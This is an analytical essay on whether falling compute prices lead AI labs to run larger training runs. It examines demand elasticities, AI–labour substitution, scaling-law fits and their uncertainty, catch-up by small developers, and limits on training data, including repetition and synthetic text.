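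AI labs also sign contracts for data centres years ahead, and must pay for them even if the market price of computing drops next month. Once the chips are running, the cost of using them for training is the revenue the lab could have earned by using them to serve customers. That cost can rise while chip prices are falling, for example if the lab launches a popular product and runs short of servers.

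In a shortage, suppliers decide how many chips each lab gets. A lab that receives 100,000 chips might have bought 200,000 at the same price, so its purchases show how many chips suppliers could deliver, not how many the lab wanted.

Demand for a single model responds more to price than demand for all paid models together. When one model gets 1% cheaper, its share of tokens rises by about 0.7%, largely at the expense of its rivals. If every paid model got 1% cheaper, customers would have no new reason to switch between them. In the demand model of Zhang and colleagues, the paid models could then take share only from free and minor models, which had about 19% of the platform's tokens in early 2026. The paid models' combined share would rise by 0.13%.

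That calculation leaves out new customers and heavier use by existing ones. The rebound depends on both, and data on market shares can't show either. The effect on training also depends on how much of the extra revenue from selling tokens the lab decides to put into its next model.

### Whether AI replaces labour

Epoch AI argues in its essay on DeepSeek that the deciding quantity is instead the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else in the economy, especially labour. For AI and labour, this is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI per worker when AI gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

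If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above one, the two are gross substitutes. When AI gets cheaper, firms shift so much work to it that its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity is below one, they are gross complements, and AI's share falls. For example, if AI became a third cheaper relative to wages, an elasticity of 2 would raise the ratio of spending on AI to spending on labour by about half, while an elasticity of 0.5 would lower it by about 18%.

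The elasticity of substitution is closely related to the price elasticity. For a firm that combines AI with labour, the standard formula is:

**price elasticity of demand for AI = (1 − s) × σ + s × η**

Here s is AI's share of the firm's costs, σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and η (eta) is the price elasticity of demand for whatever the firm sells. When AI makes up 1% of costs, the price elasticity of the firm's demand for AI is almost equal to σ. When AI makes up half, σ and η matter equally. An elasticity measured today, while most firms spend little on AI, might therefore not hold once AI makes up a large share of their costs.

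Epoch AI thinks computers were gross substitutes for other goods in their early decades and later became complements, as their share of the economy stopped rising. A saturated market could explain the change. For example, people spent heavily on their first mobile phone but have little use for a second.

The essay predicts that this pattern will not hold for AI if it can do most human work. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, while all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. If AI could fully replace labour, firms would have reason to spend roughly as much on it as they now spend on wages, so spending on computing could rise a hundredfold even without economic growth.

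This is a good reason to doubt that evidence from ordinary cloud customers will apply to future AI. The essay's historical evidence is weaker. The essay notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better methods were making training cheaper, and treats this as contradicting the idea that efficiency reduces spending. This argument has the same flaw as the crude calculation, because the two trends alone cannot show what labs would have spent without the better methods.

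Higher total spending on AI also doesn't necessarily mean more spending on the largest training run. A company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI pays for inference, possibly on a model that already exists, so labour substitution could pay for a huge number of servers without paying for a larger training run. If total spending on compute grew tenfold while the largest run's share fell by nine tenths, spending on that run would stay the same.

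AI could instead be a gross complement. With an elasticity of 0.5, a one-third fall in the price of computing would reduce spending on it, but firms would still buy about 22% more. The largest run would also grow by about 22% if its share of computing stayed the same.

Replacing labour with AI leads to larger training runs mainly through customers whose needs current models cannot yet meet. Once a model can do a job well enough, more of the money is likely to go into running it for customers. Labour substitution is therefore a reason to expect larger training runs only while there is valuable work that models cannot yet do, and only if larger runs are a good way to make them capable of it.

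### Natural experiments

A usable estimate needs a change in the price of computing that did not come from a change in demand for AI. Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought a fairly close example by doubling performance per dollar. If the elasticity is 2, that doubling should eventually have made training runs about four times larger.

The timing so far does not fit a strong response to price. Runs were already growing quickly before those chips arrived, when the price was barely falling, and the largest run seems to have only doubled in size between 2025 and 2026, after the chips arrived. But installing new chips and training a model on them takes time, so much of the response may not have appeared yet. A couple of record-breaking runs are also far too few to estimate the response from.

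Price rises could be just as informative. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5% to 34% on several AI computing products from 18 April 2026. After a 20% increase, customers would buy about 9% less if the elasticity were 0.5 and about 31% less if it were 2. Those two responses should be easy to tell apart with good customer records.

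Because the price increases varied, a researcher could compare customers of the products whose prices rose most with customers of those whose prices hardly changed. But the company said it raised prices partly because of strong AI demand, as well as supply problems and more expensive hardware. If it raised prices most where demand was growing fastest, customers would look less sensitive to price than they are. The memory shortage of 2026 has the same weakness, since AI data centres helped to cause it. An earthquake at a chip factory or a sudden fall in a country's currency would be a better test, because neither has much to do with how useful AI is.

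Export controls may offer the best chance to estimate how frontier labs respond to the price of computing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which made computing more expensive for Chinese labs without making AI any less valuable to them. If the controls doubled the price of a FLOP in China, the largest Chinese training runs should be about 29% smaller than they would otherwise have been at an elasticity of 0.5, and 75% smaller at an elasticity of 2.

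It is hard to determine how export controls changed the price of computing for Chinese labs. The controls limit which chips a lab can buy, so the effective price depends on weaker substitutes, foreign data centres and chips obtained unofficially. Chinese labs have also had more reason to develop methods that save compute, and their budgets differ from American ones for reasons unrelated to chips. A researcher would need to know what each lab paid per FLOP before and after the controls, including for computing it rented abroad.

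## Diminishing returns to larger training runs

Cheaper compute leads to a larger training run only if the lab expects the larger run to be worthwhile. Each increase in a run's size improves the model by less than the one before, so at some point labs might stop enlarging their runs no matter how cheap chips become. Researchers describe these shrinking gains using scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute.

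### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in unseen text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E (unrelated to the FLOP per dollar in the earlier profit formula) is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

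Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute must choose between more parameters and more tokens. If it balances them optimally, the reducible error (the part above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the program used for the original fit had stopped too early and that the published coefficients were rounded too coarsely. It refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours in a published chart, which raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37. The table applies both fits to compute-optimal runs.

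| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error, original fit | Reducible error, corrected fit | Total loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.207 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.145 | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.101 | 0.063 | 1.880 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.071 | 0.042 | 1.859 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.050 | 0.028 | 1.845 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes 30% of the reducible error (the part of the loss that scaling can remove) in the original fit and 34% in the corrected one. Halving the reducible error takes about 88 times more compute in the original fit and 49 times more in the corrected one. The total loss changes little at around 10²⁶ FLOP. In the corrected fit, a model trained with that much compute has an average uncertainty about the next token equivalent to choosing among 6.55 equally likely options. Ten times more compute would lower that number to 6.42, and unlimited compute would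 lower it to 6.15.

A lab that spends the same amount each year, and gets 1.49 times as much compute for it as the year before, cuts its models' reducible error by only 7% a year. Fivefold growth in compute cuts that error by 25%.

### What newer fits have changed

Newer work still finds diminishing returns but leaves much more doubt about how fast they set in. In the Chinchilla formula, parameters and data reduce the loss independently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing both together helps more than that formula predicts. Its own formula raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k, which was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's main data. For three Meta runs larger than any used in the fit, its predictions had an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula.

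When fitted to Meta's runs, the new law also gives a lower irreducible loss (E) than the Chinchilla form, 1.14 instead of 1.75. Much more of the loss is therefore reducible, but the reducible part shrinks more slowly, by about 21% for each tenfold rise in compute instead of 31%. With these coefficients, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would lower the loss by about 0.08, more than twice the 0.03 that the Chinchilla form predicts from the same runs.

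That calculation extrapolates about a million times beyond the largest run in the fit, so it shows how wide the uncertainty is and shouldn't be used as a forecast. Videau and colleagues caution that their data cannot distinguish a low floor from a term that shrinks slowly, because none of their runs came near the floor. The two laws fit the original Chinchilla measurements about equally well. There is also evidence that loss curves flatten. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a law without a floor to small models, and the law predicted a loss 0.5 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters.

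In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

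Labs can probably forecast better than this when they keep the training recipe the same at every size. *Meta Models* (2026) reports results for Delphi, an open series of runs that share one recipe. Forecasts of the loss for seven larger runs were off by 0.018 on average, and the largest of those runs used 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. A plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149. By the corrected formula, a tenfold increase in compute at that scale lowers the loss by only about 0.11, so the plain fit's error was larger than the improvement a lab would be trying to predict.

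### Error and value

A slow fall in error as training runs grow does not by itself stop cheaper computing from leading to larger runs. Suppose a lab has spent $600 million on a run. A run ten times larger would cost $5.4 billion more than repeating the first, or $3.6 billion more after the price of compute falls by a third. The lab should go ahead if the better model would earn more than this extra cost, and scaling laws do not predict earnings.

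Loss isn't a reliable guide to abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that loss falls smoothly with scale, but performance on particular tasks may improve, level off or get worse. The dispute about diminishing returns is therefore mostly about which measure of performance customers pay for.

### The case that small developers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will shrink the lead of the biggest spenders. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a lab that also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (a 1.4-fold gain each year) and better methods (2.8-fold).

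In their formula, the lab's lead in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because both developers' losses are approaching the same floor. By year ten the lab would be spending over $300 million per run for a lead less than half its peak. By year twenty a run would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, so no real lab could keep increasing its spending at this rate for that long.

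The paper also tested cases where the lab's spending grew more slowly or stopped growing after five years, and found little effect on the lead. If customers paid for low loss, a lab could stop raising its training budget and give up very little.

The evidence from real models is mixed. One paper compared models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price, and the gap on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, closed quickly. But that comparison shows how cheaply people can run good models, not how much training compute matters. When the paper used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay level or widen, though the paper described the data as inconclusive.

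Their argument assumes that labs keep training models to predict the same body of human text. They accept that it may fail if models learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss can matter a great deal in a contest, as a tiny difference in speed does in a race.

Large training runs can still be profitable even if small developers catch up. If a model earns more than it cost during the year before cheaper models match it, the lab has reason to train the next one. Faster catch-up weakens the case for giant runs because labs have less time to recover the cost.

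### The case that small gains add up over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide much of the benefit of scale. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then finishes H steps with probability p^H. The longest task that it can finish with probability s is:

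**H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)**

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of finishing 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher.

To test this, the researchers gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. The gains from size didn't seem to be diminishing, though the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

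The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption held in the experiment. Models became more likely to err when their input included their own earlier errors, and increasing model size did not fix this.

Letting models reason before answering did fix it. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100, and GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100. If reasoning is a cheaper way to extend the length of tasks models can complete, a lab may have little reason to enlarge pre-training, even if long tasks are very valuable.

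The formula also holds only if the error rate per step keeps falling towards zero. If one step in a thousand is impossible to get right, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, no model will have a 50% chance of finishing more than 693 steps.

### Compute and task length in real models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the length of the tasks a model can complete rises with compute when methods stay the same. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems: the time humans need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

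On logarithmic scales, task length rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was about 0.45, so task length grew about 2.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A single slope shared across all combinations of model family and test explained 91% of the variation within each combination. This rose to 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data, which varied because Llama 3, for example, used the same text at every model size.

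This evidence is useful but limited. It comes from two model families, and most task lengths were inferred from other tests. The trend also levelled off somewhat at the top, and a curve that allowed for this fitted slightly better.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute, so halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. When they included human researchers in the calculation, the reduction was about 45% instead of 50%. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI models would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

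Including the levelling-off lengthened the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. A slowdown causes longer delays when returns diminish, because each further ability needs a larger increase in compute.

The forecast's dates are outdated. It extends a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that task length has doubled about every three months since 2024. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers could not improve methods quickly without more compute.

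### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include all three researchers behind the meek-models argument, shows that both sides can be right. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. On most measures without a limit, a gap remains forever. The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm rises by less than 1% when compute increases from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

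The table below shows both measures for a model that starts with a 1% chance of error at each step. That chance falls as fast as the reducible error in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

| Training compute | Chance of error per step | Success on a 100-step task (bounded) | Task length with an even chance of success (unbounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 10× | 0.66% | 51% | 104 steps |
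| 100× | 0.44% | 64% | 157 steps |
| 1,000× | 0.29% | 75% | 237 steps |
| 1,000,000× | 0.085% | 92% | 813 steps |

The first tenfold increase in compute raises success on the 100-step task by about 15 percentage points, the second by 13 and the third by 10, and success can never exceed 100%. But the length of task the model can complete grows by half with each tenfold increase.

Fogelson and colleagues project a similar split from METR's data, starting from GPT-4 in 2023. With their constants, a lab with growing budgets leads a fixed-budget developer by about 33 percentage points on one-hour tasks after four years, but by only 7 points after eight years. Between those two dates, its lead in task length grows from about 10 hours to about 1,300 hours. They expect small developers to catch up in some fields and the biggest spenders to stay ahead in others, and they call for more research on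 how revenue rises with compute.

A simple calculation shows how the size of runs would change under each kind of measure. Suppose the market stays the same size, and each year methods improve threefold and FLOP per dollar rises 1.49-fold. If revenue after serving costs rises with effective compute to the power κ (kappa), the most profitable run grows each year by a factor of (3^κ × 1.49)^(1/(1−κ)). For a bounded measure, κ is negative and describes how fast the remaining gain shrinks as effective compute grows.

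| What revenue depends on | κ | Yearly growth of the run | Yearly change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a fixed task, near 100% | −0.18 | 1.19-fold | down 20% |
| Number of times the error rate has halved | 0 | 1.49-fold | none |
| Task length, with errors falling as in the table above | 0.18 | 2.1-fold | up 38% |
| Task length, with the slope from Llama and Qwen | 0.45 | 5.2-fold | up 3.5-fold |

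The last row almost exactly matches the actual growth of frontier runs and of spending on them, but this is probably a coincidence. At κ = 0.45, a lab would spend 45% of its revenue after serving costs on the final run. In Amodei's simplified example, about half of that revenue goes to all training and research, and the final run is only part of this spending. So revenue probably rises more slowly than task length, and something else, such as a growing market, explains the rest of the growth in spending.

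Runs grow even in the bounded case, because computing gets cheaper faster than the remaining gain shrinks. For runs to stop growing, κ would have to be below about −0.36, meaning that each tenfold rise in effective compute would use up at least 57% of the value still to be gained, compared with 34% for the reducible error. This threshold exists only because better methods make the same run more capable every year, leaving less for a larger run to add. If methods didn't improve, cheaper chips would make runs grow at any negative κ, though perhaps very slowly.

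### Whether recent large runs paid off

In 2025 the largest pre-training runs looked disappointing. Transformer reported that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this partly to better returns from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI's total R&D spending still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

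SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came entirely from post-training, and that each new flagship was built on GPT-4o. It also says that OpenAI had problems with pre-training and later fixed them. OpenAI's pause in scaling up pre-training is therefore weak evidence that larger runs had stopped being worthwhile.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the most encouraging result for large training runs in 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on an index that combines many tests. Gains of that size had previously taken about six months. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train it. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud were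 the first with enough parameters to make full use of that much pre-training. If so, earlier models provide little evidence about what runs of this size can achieve.

But Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research, and it has not published the details. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Mythos could have done better because it was larger, as leaked information suggests, or because of a new method that Anthropic found too late to use in Opus 4.7. Neither explanation shows whether customers paid enough extra to cover the cost of the run.

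Future gains from pre-training may be smaller. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 will be about two thirds of the improvement from 2026 to 2028, partly because training data will be scarcer. This forecast might not hold if very large models turn out to have advantages that their loss does not capture.

### What would show that returns had become too small

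The clearest evidence would come from a lab that sold two models built with the same methods and similar post-training, one trained with several times more compute than the other. If the larger model's extra revenue did not cover its extra training cost, even after the next drop in the price of compute, returns would be too low to support a larger run. Outsiders rarely see those accounts, but they could watch for several labs keeping their largest runs the same size for two or more generations despite having compute to spare.

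One smaller training run would not be enough to show diminishing returns. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, but the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is the highest yet. Researchers could also repeat the Llama and Qwen comparison on a current family of models, with harder and longer tasks. If ten times more compute no longer noticeably increased the length of tasks the models could complete, the strongest argument for giant runs would fail.

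## Limits on training data

The scaling laws in the last section assume that a lab always has more text to go with a larger model. If it doesn't, it may use cheaper compute to save money instead of doing a larger run. In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters doesn't reduce the loss caused by limited data. With the corrected exponents, that loss is about 49% of the reducible error in a balanced run, and it would remain even if an infinitely large model read the same text once. A lab with plenty of text could match that infinitely large model by making its run about 55 times larger, and could reduce the error further with still larger runs.

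A lab with a fixed amount of data can still have reason to enlarge its training run if it learns to use the data better. In Hao and Merrill's profit model, spending in this case is proportional to D²/E. A method that makes each token as useful as two doubles the size of the most profitable run, while having twice as much text quadruples it.

### The run size at which text runs out

By the 6ND formula, a run that reads D tokens of text once, with k tokens for each parameter, takes this many FLOP:

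**C = 6D²/k**

The usual Chinchilla ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives C = 0.3D², where C is training compute in FLOP and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12, which would nearly double the compute that a given stock of text can support. Labs that want cheap inference instead train smaller models on more text. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same stock supports a fifth as much compute as it does at 20.

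The best-known estimate of the stock of text comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, at 7,000 bytes of text per page, and estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens (95% interval: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They judged 10% to 40% of this good enough to train on, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens. They also judged that training on this text several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much, which raises the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens.

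| Text | Tokens | Run that uses it up, 20 tokens per parameter | Same, 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good web text, read once | 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Good web text, with repetition | 400 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that labs would use the full effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They thought labs would probably have found other data by then, so they did not expect progress to stop.

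The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the reported size of GPT-6 Astra, would need 58 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter if all the compute went to pre-training. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around early 2029. If spending stayed flat and only the price of compute fell, that would take about ten years. But at 100 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would already need 130 trillion tokens, which is more than a single pass through all the good web text would provide. Labs that train this way have probably already had to repeat text or find other sources.

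The stock of web text is growing much more slowly than training compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates that web text grows 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year. Much of the new text may also be AI-generated. *Model Collapse* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

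### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed amount of text is to train on it for more than one pass, or epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much the extra epochs help. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. In their fitted formula, four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are equivalent to about 10, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16.

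That formula can't represent harm from repetition, but models do get worse after enough epochs because they overfit, memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each additional epoch does more damage than the one before, and that the damage is greater in larger models. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model has 950 million parameters and trains for seven epochs under the 2023 law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under theirs. When they trained both, the larger model predicted text clearly better.

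Repeating text allows a larger training run on the same data, but only up to a point. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. For a dataset of 500 million tokens, it predicts that the best run has 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. That run takes about 30 times the compute of a balanced run that uses the text once. Any further compute makes the model worse, whether the lab uses it for more parameters or more epochs.

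If the same were true of frontier models, repetition would raise the ceiling about thirtyfold and then stop helping. That prediction is based on models with at most 361 million parameters, so the figure is a rough guide. Villalobos and colleagues already counted repetition in the table's 400 trillion tokens, so it can't be added again.

### Spending compute to learn more from each token

Labs can raise the ceiling by changing how they train. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and with this stronger decay, larger models always did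 better.

They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. The table gives the loss they project for each recipe with unlimited compute.

| Recipe | Projected lowest loss | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one very large model | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay, many very large models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

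The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as training on 3.75 times as much text would have. By the 6ND formula, it took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a balanced run on the same tokens. So labs can use an enormous amount of compute on a fixed amount of text if they accept little improvement for the compute they add.

But most of that compute goes into separate runs, so the largest single run doesn't have to grow with it. Making one model bigger soon brings little improvement. At 1.4 billion parameters, the single model's loss was already within about 0.04 of its projected floor. A lab also doesn't have to serve the whole ensemble to customers, since Kim and colleagues trained one small model on the output of an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

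They expect the advantage to persist with more data, but their largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, and the stock of good web text is tens of thousands of times larger. In a test on mathematics, an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion. Only about half of the gain over the default 4-billion-token run came from the ensemble, and the rest came from better settings and repeating the data.

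Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, had seemed to learn more from limited text than ordinary models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced that advantage with ordinary weight decay, but it disappeared when they gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. Hiding some of the words still helped ordinary models a little, by as much as having 1.3 times more text.

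### Pictures, private messages and old books

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the text of the indexed web would roughly quadruple the data, if a token of video taught a model as much as a token of text. They conclude that this would not prevent a shortage. Some of what a model learns from one kind of data does carry over to another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests in ordinary language. Scientific data such as genomes are far more plentiful, but it is much less clear what a language model would learn from them.

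Social media platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens, and so do messaging apps. Using all of this text would delay the shortage of training data by about a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and would gravely violate users' privacy. No single lab could get all of it, because rival companies hold the data.

Conversations with a lab's own AI are a more practical source of data, and the supply grows as the lab gains customers. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes claims by Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that human data are exhausted or have peaked, and points to AI's increasingly dynamic and private use of data. Because these conversations show where a model fails and what people want from it, they are probably more useful for improving a finished model than for a much larger pre-training run.

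Buying text adds little to the supply of training data. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reported that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the good web text. Paying people to write would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

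### Text written by models

Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model produces, causes lasting defects. Rare kinds of text disappear first, so each generation of models learns from a narrower sample. But a lab can choose what it trains on. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a new model on a mix of an existing model's output and the original human text. The new model was the same size as the existing one but much better.

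Labs can also have a model rewrite real documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made up to 32 versions of each web page and trained a small model on the mixture. The model improved as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, though the gains had nearly stopped by 32 versions. Inserting written-out reasoning between the parts of each document raised the figure to 1.80, and the gains showed less sign of levelling off. The model that wrote the new text was much larger than the one being trained, so some of the gain may have come from what the larger model had learned in its own training.

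If a method lets a given amount of text train a model as well as m times as much text would, it multiplies the size of the largest useful training run by about m², by the formula above. Training runs then grow until they reach the new limit.

| Method | Equivalent amount of text | Largest useful run | Delay if runs grow fivefold a year | Delay if runs grow 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
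| Hiding some words in training | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4 months | 1.3 years |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 1.48× | 2.2× | 6 months | 2 years |
| Added reasoning in each document | 1.80× | 3.2× | 9 months | 3 years |
| All images and video on the web | 4.2× | 18× | 1.8 years | 7 years |
| Ensembles with unlimited compute | 5.17× | 27× | 2 years | 8 years |

These delays can't simply be added together, because the methods overlap and most of the tests were tiny. The last column still matters for the effect of cheaper chips, because if training runs grew only as fast as falling prices allow, even a modest improvement in the use of data would put off a shortage for years. Rapid growth in spending, rather than cheaper chips, would make the shortage arrive soon.

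### Whether making data can absorb the extra compute

Stretching the data supply by a fixed multiple can only delay the limit. To remove it, labs would need a way to make data that keeps improving models as they use more compute on it. Researchers disagree about whether rewriting existing text can do this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared fresh text with paraphrases in models of up to 600 million parameters, and its fitted scaling law implies that paraphrasing stops helping beyond about 7 billion parameters.

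Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Unlike earlier work, they counted the compute used to write the text as part of the compute budget. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP. A 22-billion-parameter model they trained at that size predicted text better with the rewrites than without them. It also did better than the model that had written them on 10 of 16 kinds of text.

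That run doesn't settle the dispute, because it had plenty of fresh text. The rewriting model had also been trained on mathematics and code that the fresh text lacked, and its rewrites could include some of what it learned from them.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a real shortage. They used only 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter on that text, with a small amount of outside help in learning to follow instructions. For a model with 3 billion parameters, plain repetition made the results worse after three epochs. With rewrites, the loss was still falling slightly at the largest budget, nearly 300 times the compute of one balanced pass over the text, and the best mixture at that budget was 71% rewritten. This is the best evidence so far that synthetic text can keep compute useful well after repetition stops working, though the model was small and the gains were shrinking.

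Making synthetic data can take little compute. In the 22-billion-parameter run, a small rewriter used less than 2% of the total compute. A rewriter as large as the model being trained used about a third at the largest budget, and under the paper's formula for compute it could never use more than 40%. The rest goes into training, so in this case more synthetic data means a larger final run.

Generating training data could take more compute than the training itself if labs discarded most of what they generated. If a lab used a full-sized model to write ten versions of each document and kept only the best, the same formula implies that writing would take about 87% of the compute and training only 13%. Labs would then use cheaper chips mostly to produce better data, and total R&D compute could keep growing while the final training run grew much more slowly.

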